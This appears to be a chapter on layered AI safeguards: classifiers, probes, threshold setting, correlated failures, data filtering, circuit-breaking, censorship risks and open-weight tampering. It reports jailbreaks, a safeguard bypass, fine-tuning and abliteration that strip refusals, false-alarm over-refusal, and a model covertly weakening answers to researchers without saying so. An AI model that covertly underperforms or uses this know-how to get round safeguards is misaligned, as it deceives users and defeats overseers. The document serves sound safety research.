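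### What happens when a filter fires

An input filter can block the request. An output filter can check the whole answer before showing it, which makes the user wait, or it can score the answer as it appears and cut it off partway.

The service can also send the request to a weaker model, as Claude Fable 5 does. Anthropic argues that this gives users a far better experience than a refusal. When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the redirected requests included some about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (using one model's answers to train another).

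Users usually know when a filter has stopped an answer, but not always. At launch, Fable 5 deliberately gave less effective help with some requests about developing advanced language models, without telling the user. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, described the outcry that followed and Anthropic's decision to make the safeguard visible. In a statement Willison quotes, Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it takes longer to make robust, while a hidden one can be narrower and raise very few false alarms. That is an advantage, but a researcher who isn't told that an answer was weakened may waste days on it and not know to complain.

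A filter may also let the message through and record it for later review. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra whenever it uses tools, to catch misconduct by the model itself. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), this monitoring takes significant computation.

### Turning written rules into a classifier

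A classifier needs many examples of both permitted and forbidden content. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, generate them from a written list they call a constitution, which is separate from the one describing how Claude should behave. For chemical weapons, the list permits high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, and forbids help with buying or purifying restricted chemicals. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a short public account, gives the simpler example of rules that allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

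A model without safeguards writes requests and answers for every category on the list. The researchers then translate and paraphrase these examples and rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks, so the classifier learns to recognise the content in many forms. They add harmless requests from contractors to reduce false alarms. When a new danger appears, the developer can edit the list, generate new examples and retrain the classifier without changing the chatbot.

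The system uses two classifiers, both of them fine-tuned language models. One checks the user's input. The other scores the answer after every token and stops it if the score passes a threshold. Each training answer has a single label $y$, which is 1 if the answer as a whole is harmful and 0 if it is not. For an answer with tokens $t_1, \dots, t_T$, training minimises

$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}} + \sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{BCE}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_1, \dots, t_k)\big).$$

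BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as the predicted probability moves away from the label. The sum trains the classifier to predict the label of the whole answer from each partial version of it. The first term, weighted by $\lambda$, is the ordinary loss for predicting text and helps prevent overfitting. As training goes on, the team gradually replaces each prediction with the highest one so far in the answer, because a service that has cut off an answer at one token can't undo that decision at the next.

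Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype classifier filter that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one approach that works on nearly every forbidden question in a field. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more in total. Nobody got answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. One report seemed to succeed, but only because a software error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary claude.ai traffic, which made it far too strict for a real product.

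An improved version, which covered only chemical weapons, used smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content. Researchers tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts. The share that succeeded fell from 86% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone to 4.4% with the classifiers. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7% and refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In the sample of 5,000 conversations, that is about 19 extra refusals, which could be due to chance.

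The increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions. Covering more subjects also raised the number of false alarms. The improved method wrongly refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic when the list covered all four kinds of weapon.

Testers have found ways past each generation of these filters, including one universal jailbreak in a week-long public trial in February 2025.

### Judging the question and the answer together

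Cunningham and colleagues published a successor in January 2026. The old output classifier read only the answer, but some answers look innocent without the question. The new "exchange classifier" reads both. It needed 50% more computation than the old pair of classifiers, so the team looked for ways to run it less often.

In the final system, a probe scores all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5. The decision on those exchanges depends on a weighted sum of the two scores,

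$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

The probe can raise many false alarms without much harm because they lead only to a closer look. It also tends to make different mistakes from the classifier, and combining the two worked better than combining two separate classifiers. OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for biology, but its first stage only checks whether the conversation is about biology.

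Training a probe to act in the middle of an answer is awkward, because the label covers the whole exchange and a harmful exchange can start exactly like a harmless one. If every token counted equally, training would push the probe towards a probability of 50% on the shared opening. Cunningham's team therefore weights the loss at token $t$ by

$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t)}{\sum_s \exp(\bar z_s)},$$

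where $\bar z_t$ is the probe's average score over the last 16 tokens. Tokens that look harmless get little weight, so the probe can score the opening as harmless at almost no cost. A confident false alarm gets a large weight and a heavy penalty. The averaging also stops a single odd token from setting off the filter.

The table compares four versions of the system. A serious breach here means an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

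| System | Computation (old design = 100) | Serious breaches | Attempts | Real traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design, separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050 |

The clearest improvement is in computational overhead. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

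The improvement in protection is less certain. At the old design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four serious breaches, and the difference between four and one could easily be luck. The three newer systems together had 8 breaches in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 at the old rate, so reading both sides probably does help. But the comparison is rough because the chatbot being protected and some of the questions and payments changed between rounds.

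Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Most of that drop can't be due to the new design, because the old design refused only 0.073% of real traffic when Cunningham's team rebuilt it for comparison. The version without a probe had an even lower refusal rate than the final one. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, which could be a problem for someone like the student of crop protection.

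### Testing a filter without sharing secrets

Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, to build a classifier that detects dangerous questions about nuclear weapons. The NNSA had to keep much of its knowledge about what such questions look like classified, and Anthropic had to protect the privacy of the users whose conversations it could test the classifier on.

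NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that distinguish possible weapons work from discussion of nuclear energy, medicine or policy, in a form the company was allowed to see. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. The company used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the agency, which checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. The two sides repeated this process to improve the classifier. They did all of this without the agency seeing users' conversations or Anthropic seeing classified material.

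Anthropic reports that in this preliminary test the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Since every mistake was a missed harmful prompt, these figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful, a far higher share than in real traffic. The test also had too few harmless prompts to measure a low rate of false alarms. If there were 100 of them, a filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages would have had about a one in three chance of flagging none.

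When Anthropic tried the classifier on a share of real conversations, it wrongly flagged some discussions of nuclear weapons at a time when news from the Middle East had many people talking about them. A second step, in which an automated system summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also flagged Anthropic's own testers, who were sending deliberately worrying prompts and didn't know it was running. This is good evidence that it can detect harmful requests outside the original test, but Anthropic has not published its error rates on real traffic.

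### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate filter raises mostly false alarms when harmful messages are rare. Suppose a service receives a million messages, 100 of them harmful, and its filter detects 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The filter would raise 95 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones.

If $b$ is the share of messages that are harmful, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the probability that a flagged message is harmful is

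$$\frac{d\,b}{d\,b + f\,(1-b)} \approx \frac{95}{95 + 1{,}000} \approx 8.7\%.$$

The filter judges 99.9% of all messages correctly, but only 8.7% of the messages it flags are harmful. Detecting every harmful message would raise that share to just 9.1%, while cutting false alarms by 90% would raise it to 49%.

These rates may be good enough for automatic blocking. One harmless message in a thousand gets a refusal or an answer from a weaker model, while the filter stops 95 of the 100 harmful ones. But the false alarms won't be spread evenly. If all 1,000 fall among 10,000 questions about chemistry, the service blocks one chemistry question in ten, and chemists may well stop using it.

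The same rates are much worse if an alarm leads to a closed account or a report to the police, because this would happen to about ten innocent people for every guilty one. A human should check each flagged message first. At five minutes each, 1,095 alarms take about 91 hours, which a small team could manage. A service with a billion messages a day would need 91,000 hours of review a day, or more than 11,000 people working eight-hour shifts. These reviewers would spend most of their time reading the private conversations of people who had done nothing wrong.

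A second automatic check can make human review manageable. If it keeps 95% of the true alarms and removes 95% of the false ones, about 90 true and 50 false alarms remain, so nearly two thirds of what the reviewers read is harmful. This assumes that the two checks don't make the same mistakes, which is one reason to combine a probe with a separate classifier. Reviewers can also look for accounts that set off the filter repeatedly, although a virologist might do so every day for legitimate work.

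### Setting the threshold

Anthropic sets its filters to block some requests that it believes are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the margin also limits the damage from minor jailbreaks, because many of them unlock only requests within it.

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). They also block a large share of low-risk dual uses, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. Benign uses, such as debugging, should get through, and Anthropic counts any block of a benign use as a likely false alarm.

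The margin grew in June 2026, after Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The US government restricted foreign access to the model, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone. Within three weeks, it had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging. Anthropic said several less capable models could find the same software flaws, so users put up with more false alarms for protection against a fairly small danger.

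Anthropic later relaxed its biology filter, which had blocked almost every biology question at launch. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments and retrained the classifier. These changes produced the 85% fall in biology blocks. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally flags dangerous requests, but it did not publish how many more of them now get through. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the fall came from more accurate classification and how much from a looser threshold.

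No threshold can separate a security tester from a criminal who asks for the same exploit, because they differ in who they are and whether they have the system owner's permission. Anthropic has therefore begun to verify some users instead of relying only on their messages. Life scientists who pass its checks can use models with less restrictive biology filters.

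## How the layers work together

Developers combine layers because several imperfect ones can do better together than one very good one. Suppose that three layers miss 10%, 5% and 20% of harmful requests, and that a request succeeds only if it gets past all of them. If their errors are independent, the share that succeeds is

$$0.10 \times 0.05 \times 0.20 = 0.001,$$

or 0.1%. Now suppose instead that 2% of harmful requests defeat all three layers, perhaps because the wording is too vague for any of them to recognise the harm. The combined miss rate is then about 2%, some twenty times higher. Improving a single layer also achieves much less. Halving the 20% miss rate would halve the combined rate if the errors were independent, but it would barely change the 2% unless the better layer caught some of the requests that the others miss.

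In an extreme example from Dung and Mai's *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together only once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they always failed in the same cases, which is no better than having one safeguard. Nuclear engineers call a fault that defeats several safeguards at once a common cause failure. According to *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), plant operators guard against it by using safety equipment with different designs or from different manufacturers.

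False alarms accumulate, because a harmless request gets an answer only if every layer allows it. If three layers wrongly block 1%, 2% and 3% of harmless requests, and their errors are independent, together they block

$$1 - 0.99 \times 0.98 \times 0.97 \approx 5.9\%.$$

Overlap between the layers lowers the total only slightly. Even if the strictest layer blocked everything that the other two block, the total would still be 3%.

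Real layers usually fall somewhere between independence and complete overlap. For two layers with miss rates $a$ and $b$, the share of requests that both miss is

$$ab + r\sqrt{ab\,(1-a)(1-b)},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between their errors. With miss rates of 10% and 5%, independent layers would both miss 0.5% of harmful requests. A correlation of only 0.3 raises that to about 2.5%.

### Layers that miss the same requests

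Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, looked for shared errors without any attacker. Karne used a language model to write indirect, direct and blunt versions of 647 harmful requests from public tests, keeping the user's aim the same. Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones. When it answered a request only in softer wording, the answer was usually harmful.

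The seven runtime filters in the study had the same weakness, whether they read the text or Gemma's internal activity. Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta, flagged 94% of the blunt requests but only 15% of the indirect ones. It caught 26% of the indirect requests that Gemma refused and 4% of those that Gemma answered. The 4% matters more, because a filter adds no protection by catching a request that the model would have refused anyway.

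Adding a second filter helped only slightly more than making one filter stricter. In 15 of the 21 possible pairs, both filters missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The best single filter missed 153 of the 344 requests that Gemma answered only when the wording was softer. The best pair missed 108, but it also increased false alarms from 1% to 1.8% of ordinary messages. When Karne made the single filter strict enough to raise as many false alarms as the pair, it missed 116.

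Training can remove part of the shared weakness. Karne retrained one filter on harmful and harmless requests, each written at all three levels of bluntness, so that bluntness no longer indicated whether a request was harmful. The filter then caught 89% of the indirect requests that Gemma answers, up from 24%. But it also wrongly flagged 9.4% of harmless prompts containing words like "kill", up from 0.4%. A further version halved these errors. The experiment used single messages in English, and models wrote most of the variants, so the exact rates may differ in real conversations.

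Layers can also fail together because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) put seven safeguards around a small open model from 2023 and attacked them separately and together. The choice of harmful request explained 69% of the variation in whether an attack succeeded. They found no pair of safeguards that clearly failed together more often than such differences between requests would explain, so layers that tend to fail together do not necessarily share a flaw.

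The full stack refused more harmless prompts than tests of its separate safeguards suggested. In those separate tests, 60 of 100 harmless prompts were refused by at least one safeguard. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. These prompts were written to resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would meet far fewer refusals. One likely reason for the increase is that some safeguards changed what the others had to process. One added a system prompt that encouraged refusals, and another ran several altered copies of the prompt and took a vote. An operator who adds up error rates measured on separate layers could badly underestimate how many legitimate users the whole service turns away.

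### Dangerous text in the prompt

Pre-training data filtering removes knowledge, and safety tuning trains the model to withhold what remains, so the two seem to complement each other. However, a model can still use information that it never learned in training if someone supplies it.

*Deep Ignorance* tested whether models trained on filtered data could still use biology information given in the prompt. O'Brien's team took 1,000 abstracts from the biology papers behind WMDP and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. An expert would know the answer unaided, while a non-expert would find the question hard without the abstract and trivial with it. Each model answered every question with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well with the abstract, because filtering had removed facts about biology but not their ability to read.

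The team then added circuit-breaking, a post-training method that disrupts the internal activity behind harmful answers. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, introduced it as an alternative to training refusals. It uses two sets of text, one harmful and one ordinary, and compares the model's internal state $h_{\text{new}}$ during training with the state $h_{\text{old}}$ of a frozen copy of the original. Training minimises

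$$c_s \max\big(0, \cos(h_{\text{old}}(x_s), h_{\text{new}}(x_s))\big) + c_r \,\lVert h_{\text{old}}(x_r) - h_{\text{new}}(x_r) \rVert,$$

where $x_s$ is a harmful text and $x_r$ an ordinary one. At the start the two models are identical, so the cosine is 1. The first term pushes the new state for harmful text towards a right angle with the old one, where the cosine is 0 and the model can no longer continue the text sensibly. The second term keeps the state for ordinary text where it was. Its weight, $c_r$, starts at zero and rises during training, while $c_s$ falls by half.

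The harmful set contains harmful answers without the requests that led to them. If the requests were included, a safety-tuned model would prepare to refuse, and training would then disrupt the refusal instead of the harmful answer.

Circuit-breaking covers a gap in ordinary safety tuning, which mainly affects the first few words of an answer. Given the start of a harmful answer, the original Llama 3 8B complied 84.9% of the time and the circuit-broken version 3.3%. Across ten tests, nine of them attacks, average compliance fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, while a standard score for chat quality fell only from 8.05 to 8.00.

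In O'Brien's experiment, filtered models with circuit-breaking also resisted answering the biology questions when given the abstract. Filtering alone did less well than circuit-breaking against prompts that began with 16 example questions and answers, but adding circuit-breaking made the filtered models robust to them. No combination the team tested withstood further training on dangerous biology together with supplied text. The pairing still looks useful on a closed service, where users can't retrain the model. But it may have a drawback that these multiple-choice tests would not detect, since a model that can't use a virology abstract presumably can't summarise one for a virologist either.

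### What web search does to filtering

Many chatbots can now search the web, which routinely puts outside text into the prompt. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a model may retrieve online what its developer left out of training, and that this limits what any safeguard applied in training can guarantee. For example, a chatbot could use its search tool to find papers that its developer had removed from the training corpus.

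O'Brien and colleagues reply that a chatbot adds little danger in such cases, because anyone could run the same search without it. This is fair for a single fact, but less convincing for a beginner who doesn't know what to search for or can't tell which of twenty papers matter. A capable model with a search tool might do both for them. The open-book test can't settle the question, because each abstract already contained the answer, so there was no need to search for it or combine sources.

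Filtering could still help if a model needs background knowledge to interpret what it finds through search. A model trained without virology texts may copy a step from a paper and fail to detect that the step won't work. Nobody seems to have tested this with a strong model. The operator of a closed service can also restrict which pages the search tool returns and run its classifiers on the retrieved text as well as on the user's message.

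### Refusing what the model doesn't know

Removing knowledge could also make safety tuning harder. If a model needs knowledge of a danger to refuse sensibly, a filtered model might refuse at random. Rathi and Radford tested this on the 1.8-billion-parameter models from which they had removed medical knowledge. They fine-tuned the models to refuse common health questions and answer ordinary requests, then tested them on new examples of both.

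The model trained with token removal, which replaces each medical token with a blank, refused about twice as many of the health questions as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking, which still lets the model read medical tokens as context, refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Filtering can therefore help or hinder later safety tuning, depending on the method.

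This seems to conflict with the studies in which some exposure to toxic text made a model easier to train. Rathi and Radford attribute the difference to what the model has to recognise. After token removal, a medical question is full of words the model was rarely trained on, so it can learn to refuse whatever looks unfamiliar. It can't recognise toxicity this way, because most of the words in an insult also appear in harmless text, so it has to judge how they are used.

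If this is right, a filtered model should distinguish medicine from other subjects but have difficulty distinguishing one branch of medicine from another. Rathi and Radford tested this by training simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. The classifiers separated medical from non-medical tokens nearly as well in filtered models as in unfiltered ones. They did much worse at separating neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore train such a model to refuse all medical questions, but probably not to refuse questions on infectious disease while answering those on neurology.

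In *Mark, Don't Erase*, researchers at NAVER, a South Korean internet company, study fine distinctions of this kind and reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They trained a model to refuse hazardous biology questions, but also to give the hazardous answer after a special marker. This model refused 33 of 166 ordinary virology exam questions, compared with 97 for a version trained only to refuse.

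To test whether knowledge caused the improvement, researchers varied the share of correct answers in the marked training examples from 30% to 100%. Models that knew more of the hazardous material were better at refusing questions about it without also refusing general virology questions. The correlation was moderate (0.54 across 24 training runs), and none of the models compared had been trained on filtered data.

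The two results are fairly consistent with each other. A model needs no knowledge of a subject to refuse all requests about it, but it does need that knowledge to separate acceptable requests from harmful ones. For weapons, most developers want the model to separate vaccine research from harmful uses of the same techniques.

### Different knowledge for different users

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can give different users access to different levels of knowledge. It can follow the computer security rule of least privilege, which gives each user only the access their work requires. Roland and colleagues describe separately trained models for different groups of users as the gold standard, but each model needs its own training run.

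O'Brien's team suggest a cheaper arrangement that makes use of a weakness of filtering, which is that a filtered model can still use restricted information when it is given the text. Everybody uses the same filtered model, but vetted users also get access to a database of dual-use papers, which the model can read when they ask a question. The company can update the database without retraining the model, record who consults it and withdraw access at once. However, circuit-breaking impairs the model's ability to use such text, so an operator who wanted both would need one version with circuit-breaking for the public and another without it for vetted users.

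Retrieved papers may also be a poor substitute for expertise. An assistant for virologists has to notice when an experiment is badly designed, and a few documents in the prompt may not be enough for that. Virologists might need a second model trained further on the missing subject, or the removable modules that Roland's team developed. Four modules can be switched on or off independently, so a single training run gives 16 levels of access. In the team's tests, switching on all four left performance on each subject about the same, whereas small add-ons trained separately for each subject tended to interfere with each other when combined.

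Other methods keep all the knowledge in one set of weights and control access to the restricted part. One example is the marker in *Mark, Don't Erase*, which only the company's servers can insert properly. Users gained nothing by typing it themselves, as refusals of hazardous questions rose slightly, from 86.3% to 88.8%. The company could presumably insert it for vetted users. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) proposes a similar method for downloadable models, in which a secret key switches the same weights to a configuration containing the restricted knowledge.

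All of these arrangements depend on careful vetting, and a thief with a vetted user's password would get the full service. They differ more in what happens when a member of the public gets past the refusals. A public model trained on filtered text contains less dangerous knowledge to extract. If the model contains everything, as with the marker or with Claude Fable 5, which uses classifiers around a model it shares with Mythos 5, a successful trick can bring out the dangerous knowledge.

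### A censor's toolkit

The methods in both layers work equally well on any subject. A filter that removes papers on nerve agents could be built to remove accounts of a massacre instead, and a model can learn to decline questions about a president as easily as questions about explosives. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that alignment researchers are unintentionally building a toolkit for censors, and that governments and companies already use it.

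Chinese developers reportedly use keyword lists to remove politically "problematic" text from their training data. For safety tuning, China's internet regulator reportedly requires between 5,000 and 10,000 prompts that a model must decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. At the system prompt layer, the changes to Grok's prompt have been cited as an example of a company imposing its owner's views. In an example of runtime filtering, *Financial Times* journalists watched the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal.

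Censorship of training text can also affect models whose makers never intended to censor them. Western models sometimes withhold political information when users write in Simplified Chinese, because state censors have already filtered much of the Chinese text available for training.

Almost any safeguard suppresses something, so Ball and Hackemann distinguish misuse from ordinary caution. They count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as access to information, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who cannot see or challenge the decision. By this standard, withholding a recipe for a nerve agent is easy to defend and hiding the events of Tiananmen Square in 1989 is not, though disputes about hate speech would remain difficult.

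The best reply is that censors don't need this research. A government can ban a foreign model, as China has done, and crude keyword lists are already enough for its purposes. If safety work were abandoned, those governments would still have their tools, while everyone else would lose protections against weapons and fraud. Ball and Hackemann themselves raise the point about bans, and they don't want alignment research to stop.

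The reply defends the research, but it doesn't remove the worry. People are less likely to notice a precise filter in a chatbot that remains excellent at cooking, mathematics and most of history than a government ban on the chatbot. Better safeguards also make censorship harder to escape. Some people regard jailbreaks as insurance for users under repressive governments, much like the virtual private networks that get round blocked websites. A jailbreak can defeat a trained refusal, but it can't recover an event that was missing from the model's training data. Data filtering would therefore be the most effective layer for a censor, for the same reason that it is attractive against weapons. It would also be the most expensive, since it means training a model from scratch.

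### Telling safety from censorship

A user who gets a refusal usually can't tell which layer produced it or why. Ball and Hackemann want developers to release their policies, methods and training data, at least to independent auditors. Applied layer by layer, that could look like this:

| Layer | What the public could see | What auditors could check |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data filter | Subjects removed, and how much text for each | Word lists, classifiers and a random sample of removed documents |
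| Safety tuning | The written policy, and the number of refusal examples on each subject | The examples themselves |
| System prompt | The full text with a history of changes | Whether the published text is the one in use |
| Runtime filters | Subjects covered, false-alarm rates, and a notice whenever a filter acts | The rules given to the classifier, and a sample of blocked messages without personal details |

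Auditors are necessary because complete openness would defeat the purpose of some filters. A public list of the most useful papers for making a biological weapon would help anyone who wanted to make one. O'Brien's team withheld the documents they had removed for this reason, but they released their filtering code and the models trained with and without it. Anyone can ask both models the same questions and compare their answers to see what knowledge the filter removed. Commercial developers are unlikely to train a large model twice just for this comparison, but they could publish far more than they do.

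Disclosure does little when the government that would enforce it is the censor. Ball and Hackemann therefore also call for standard tests of suppressed information that outsiders can run without a developer's help. Existing tests mostly cover Chinese censorship or a narrow set of topics, such as historical figures. A broader test could ask matching questions about many governments in several languages. If a chatbot described one government's massacres in detail but declined to discuss another's, its developer would struggle to justify the difference as a safety measure.

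## Open weights: which layers survive release

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, and the developer no longer controls the system around it. Whoever runs the model decides what text comes before the conversation, so the system prompt becomes optional. Runtime filters become optional too. A developer can publish some alongside the weights, which Casper and colleagues consider very valuable, but anyone who has the model can leave them out. The developer also can't see conversations, check who its users are, notice repeated misuse or close an account.

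Safety tuning and pre-training data filtering both remain in place when a model's weights are released, because their effects are stored in the weights. Removing either means changing the weights, usually by further training, and researchers call a safeguard tamper-resistant if removing it takes a lot of work. Safety tuning is easy to undo because the model already has the knowledge and only has to stop refusing requests. If filtering kept the model from learning a subject, an attacker has to teach it that subject, which takes suitable text as well as computing power.

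### Six training steps

Qi and colleagues measured how quickly training on harmful examples undoes refusals in the chat version of Llama 2 7B. They trained the model on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, then tested it on their standard set of 330 requests. Before this training, it gave harmful answers to 1.5% of the test requests. That rose to 22.4% after two training steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights), 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

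Further fine-tuning removed the safety tuning quickly because the safety tuning was shallow. The fine-tuning mostly changed the first few tokens of an answer, where the refusals had been.

Qi's team also designed a way of fine-tuning that discourages large changes to those first tokens, and it made the refusals last longer. This could help a company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its servers, but it doesn't stop someone who has the weights from training them in the ordinary way.

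Llama 2 dates from 2023, but newer models have the same weakness. Researchers at the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI security, tested 21 of the most popular open-weight language models and found that they could tamper with every one, according to the university's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. This is to be expected because, as Casper and colleagues point out, enough training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. Developers can only hope to make tampering take more effort than it is worth.

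### Losing safety by accident

Many people who fine-tune a model don't want to remove its safeguards. A hospital, for example, might train one on its own letters so that it learns the house style. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how such harmless training affects refusals. They fine-tuned two chat models on ordinary instructions and answers that included no harmful requests or refusals. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, while LoRA, a lighter method, trains only a small set of added weights.

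| Harmful requests answered (%) | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 6.2 | 7.3 |
| Full fine-tuning, 100 harmless examples | 75.4 | 63.6 |
| Full fine-tuning, 5,000 harmless examples | 71.2 | 57.9 |
| LoRA, 100 harmless examples | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| LoRA, 5,000 harmless examples | 44.8 | 9.1 |

Full fine-tuning lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, which is barely better than guessing. A company would probably notice this much damage and try gentler settings, so the 75.4% figure may overstate the danger for careful companies.

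Two other results are harder to dismiss. Qwen's MMLU score fell by less than five points after training on 100 examples, but its rate of harmful answers rose to 63.6%. After LoRA training on 5,000 examples, Llama still scored 65.3% on MMLU while answering 44.8% of the harmful requests. The owner of such a model would think it worked well and have little reason to test its refusals.

More safety tuning beforehand didn't solve the problem. After Guo's team trained both models on about 10,000 more refusal examples, neither answered any of the harmful requests. But after full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, Llama answered 59.6% of the harmful requests and Qwen answered 67.5%.

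Screening the new data would not be enough either. Earlier research had blamed the loss of safety on a few unusual examples whose effect on the weights conflicts with that of the safety tuning. When Guo and colleagues picked the 100 examples that conflicted least, the Llama models did somewhat better in most cases but still answered more than half of the harmful requests.

What seems to happen is that the model goes on recognising the danger but stops acting on it. In the damaged model, the internal signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended up stronger. To find where the change happened, the team copied the internal state at one layer of the safe model into the damaged one and calculated

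$$\text{effect} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{damaged}}}{m_{\text{safe}} - m_{\text{damaged}}},$$

where $m$ is the score of the likeliest refusal word minus that of the likeliest word of compliance. An effect of 1 means that the copied state restored the refusal completely. At the last layer it was 0.969. That sounds decisive, but after the last layer the model only has to convert its state into word scores, so copying that state was almost bound to restore the refusal.

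The ease of repair is better evidence. After the damage done by 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought harmful answers back to zero. After 5,000, it took 50. In the Llama model with the most safety tuning, merely starting each answer with an apology cut harmful answers from 59.6% to 2.1%. An honest customer can therefore fix the problem cheaply, provided they know to look for it. (The team checked that general ability mostly survived the repair, but those tests don't measure over-refusal.)

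### When reasoning makes a model less safe

Training a model to reason can also affect its safety. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) compared VibeThinker-3B, a small model that does very well at mathematics, with Qwen2.5-3B, the model it was built from. Each model answered each of 200 harmful requests eight times. A judge model rated 15.4% of VibeThinker's responses unsafe, counting any harmful help in its visible reasoning, compared with 10.5% of Qwen's.

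Some of this kind of loss may come from how people run a model rather than from its training. The same Qwen3 weights can produce answers with or without reasoning first. Switching reasoning on raised the share of unsafe final answers at all four sizes tested. The share rose from 31.7% to 40.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model but only from 18.3% to 20.0% in the largest, where chance could explain the difference. A developer who tests an open model in one mode can't assume the results hold in the other.

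Latif and colleagues then tried to repair VibeThinker with only 30 requests, half of them harmless. Their method makes 30 slightly different copies of the model at random, scores the answers of each, and moves the weights towards the copies that did best. It also pulls the weights back towards where they started, so that the model keeps its other skills:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha\, g_t - \alpha \lambda\,(\theta_t - \theta_0).$$

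Here $\theta_t$ stands for the current weights, $\theta_0$ for the original ones and $g_t$ for the direction of improvement. The step size is $\alpha$, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the pull. Unsafe responses fell to 9.9%, and accuracy on 200 mathematics problems fell only from 93.0% to 92.5%.

During training, the model had a system prompt telling it to refuse harmful requests and help with harmless ones. The researchers tested it without the prompt because people who download a model may never use one. The improvement is therefore in the weights, so people who download the model get it even without the prompt.

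The evidence for the repair is weak, though. The team trained one model once with each method, used the same judge to score both the training and the test, and had already looked at the test requests in earlier trial runs. They also did not properly test for over-refusal.

### Altered models in circulation

People who want a model without safeguards seldom have to train one, because others have already shared theirs. In July 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", according to Stokel-Walker's (2026) article for the news site Transformer, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. Abliteration changes a model's weights so that it stops refusing. In a May report carried by the US public radio station WYSU (2026), NPR put the number at over 6,000, compared with about 600 in 2024. NPR also reported that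 removing the safeguards once took time and deep expertise but had become far more accessible in recent months.

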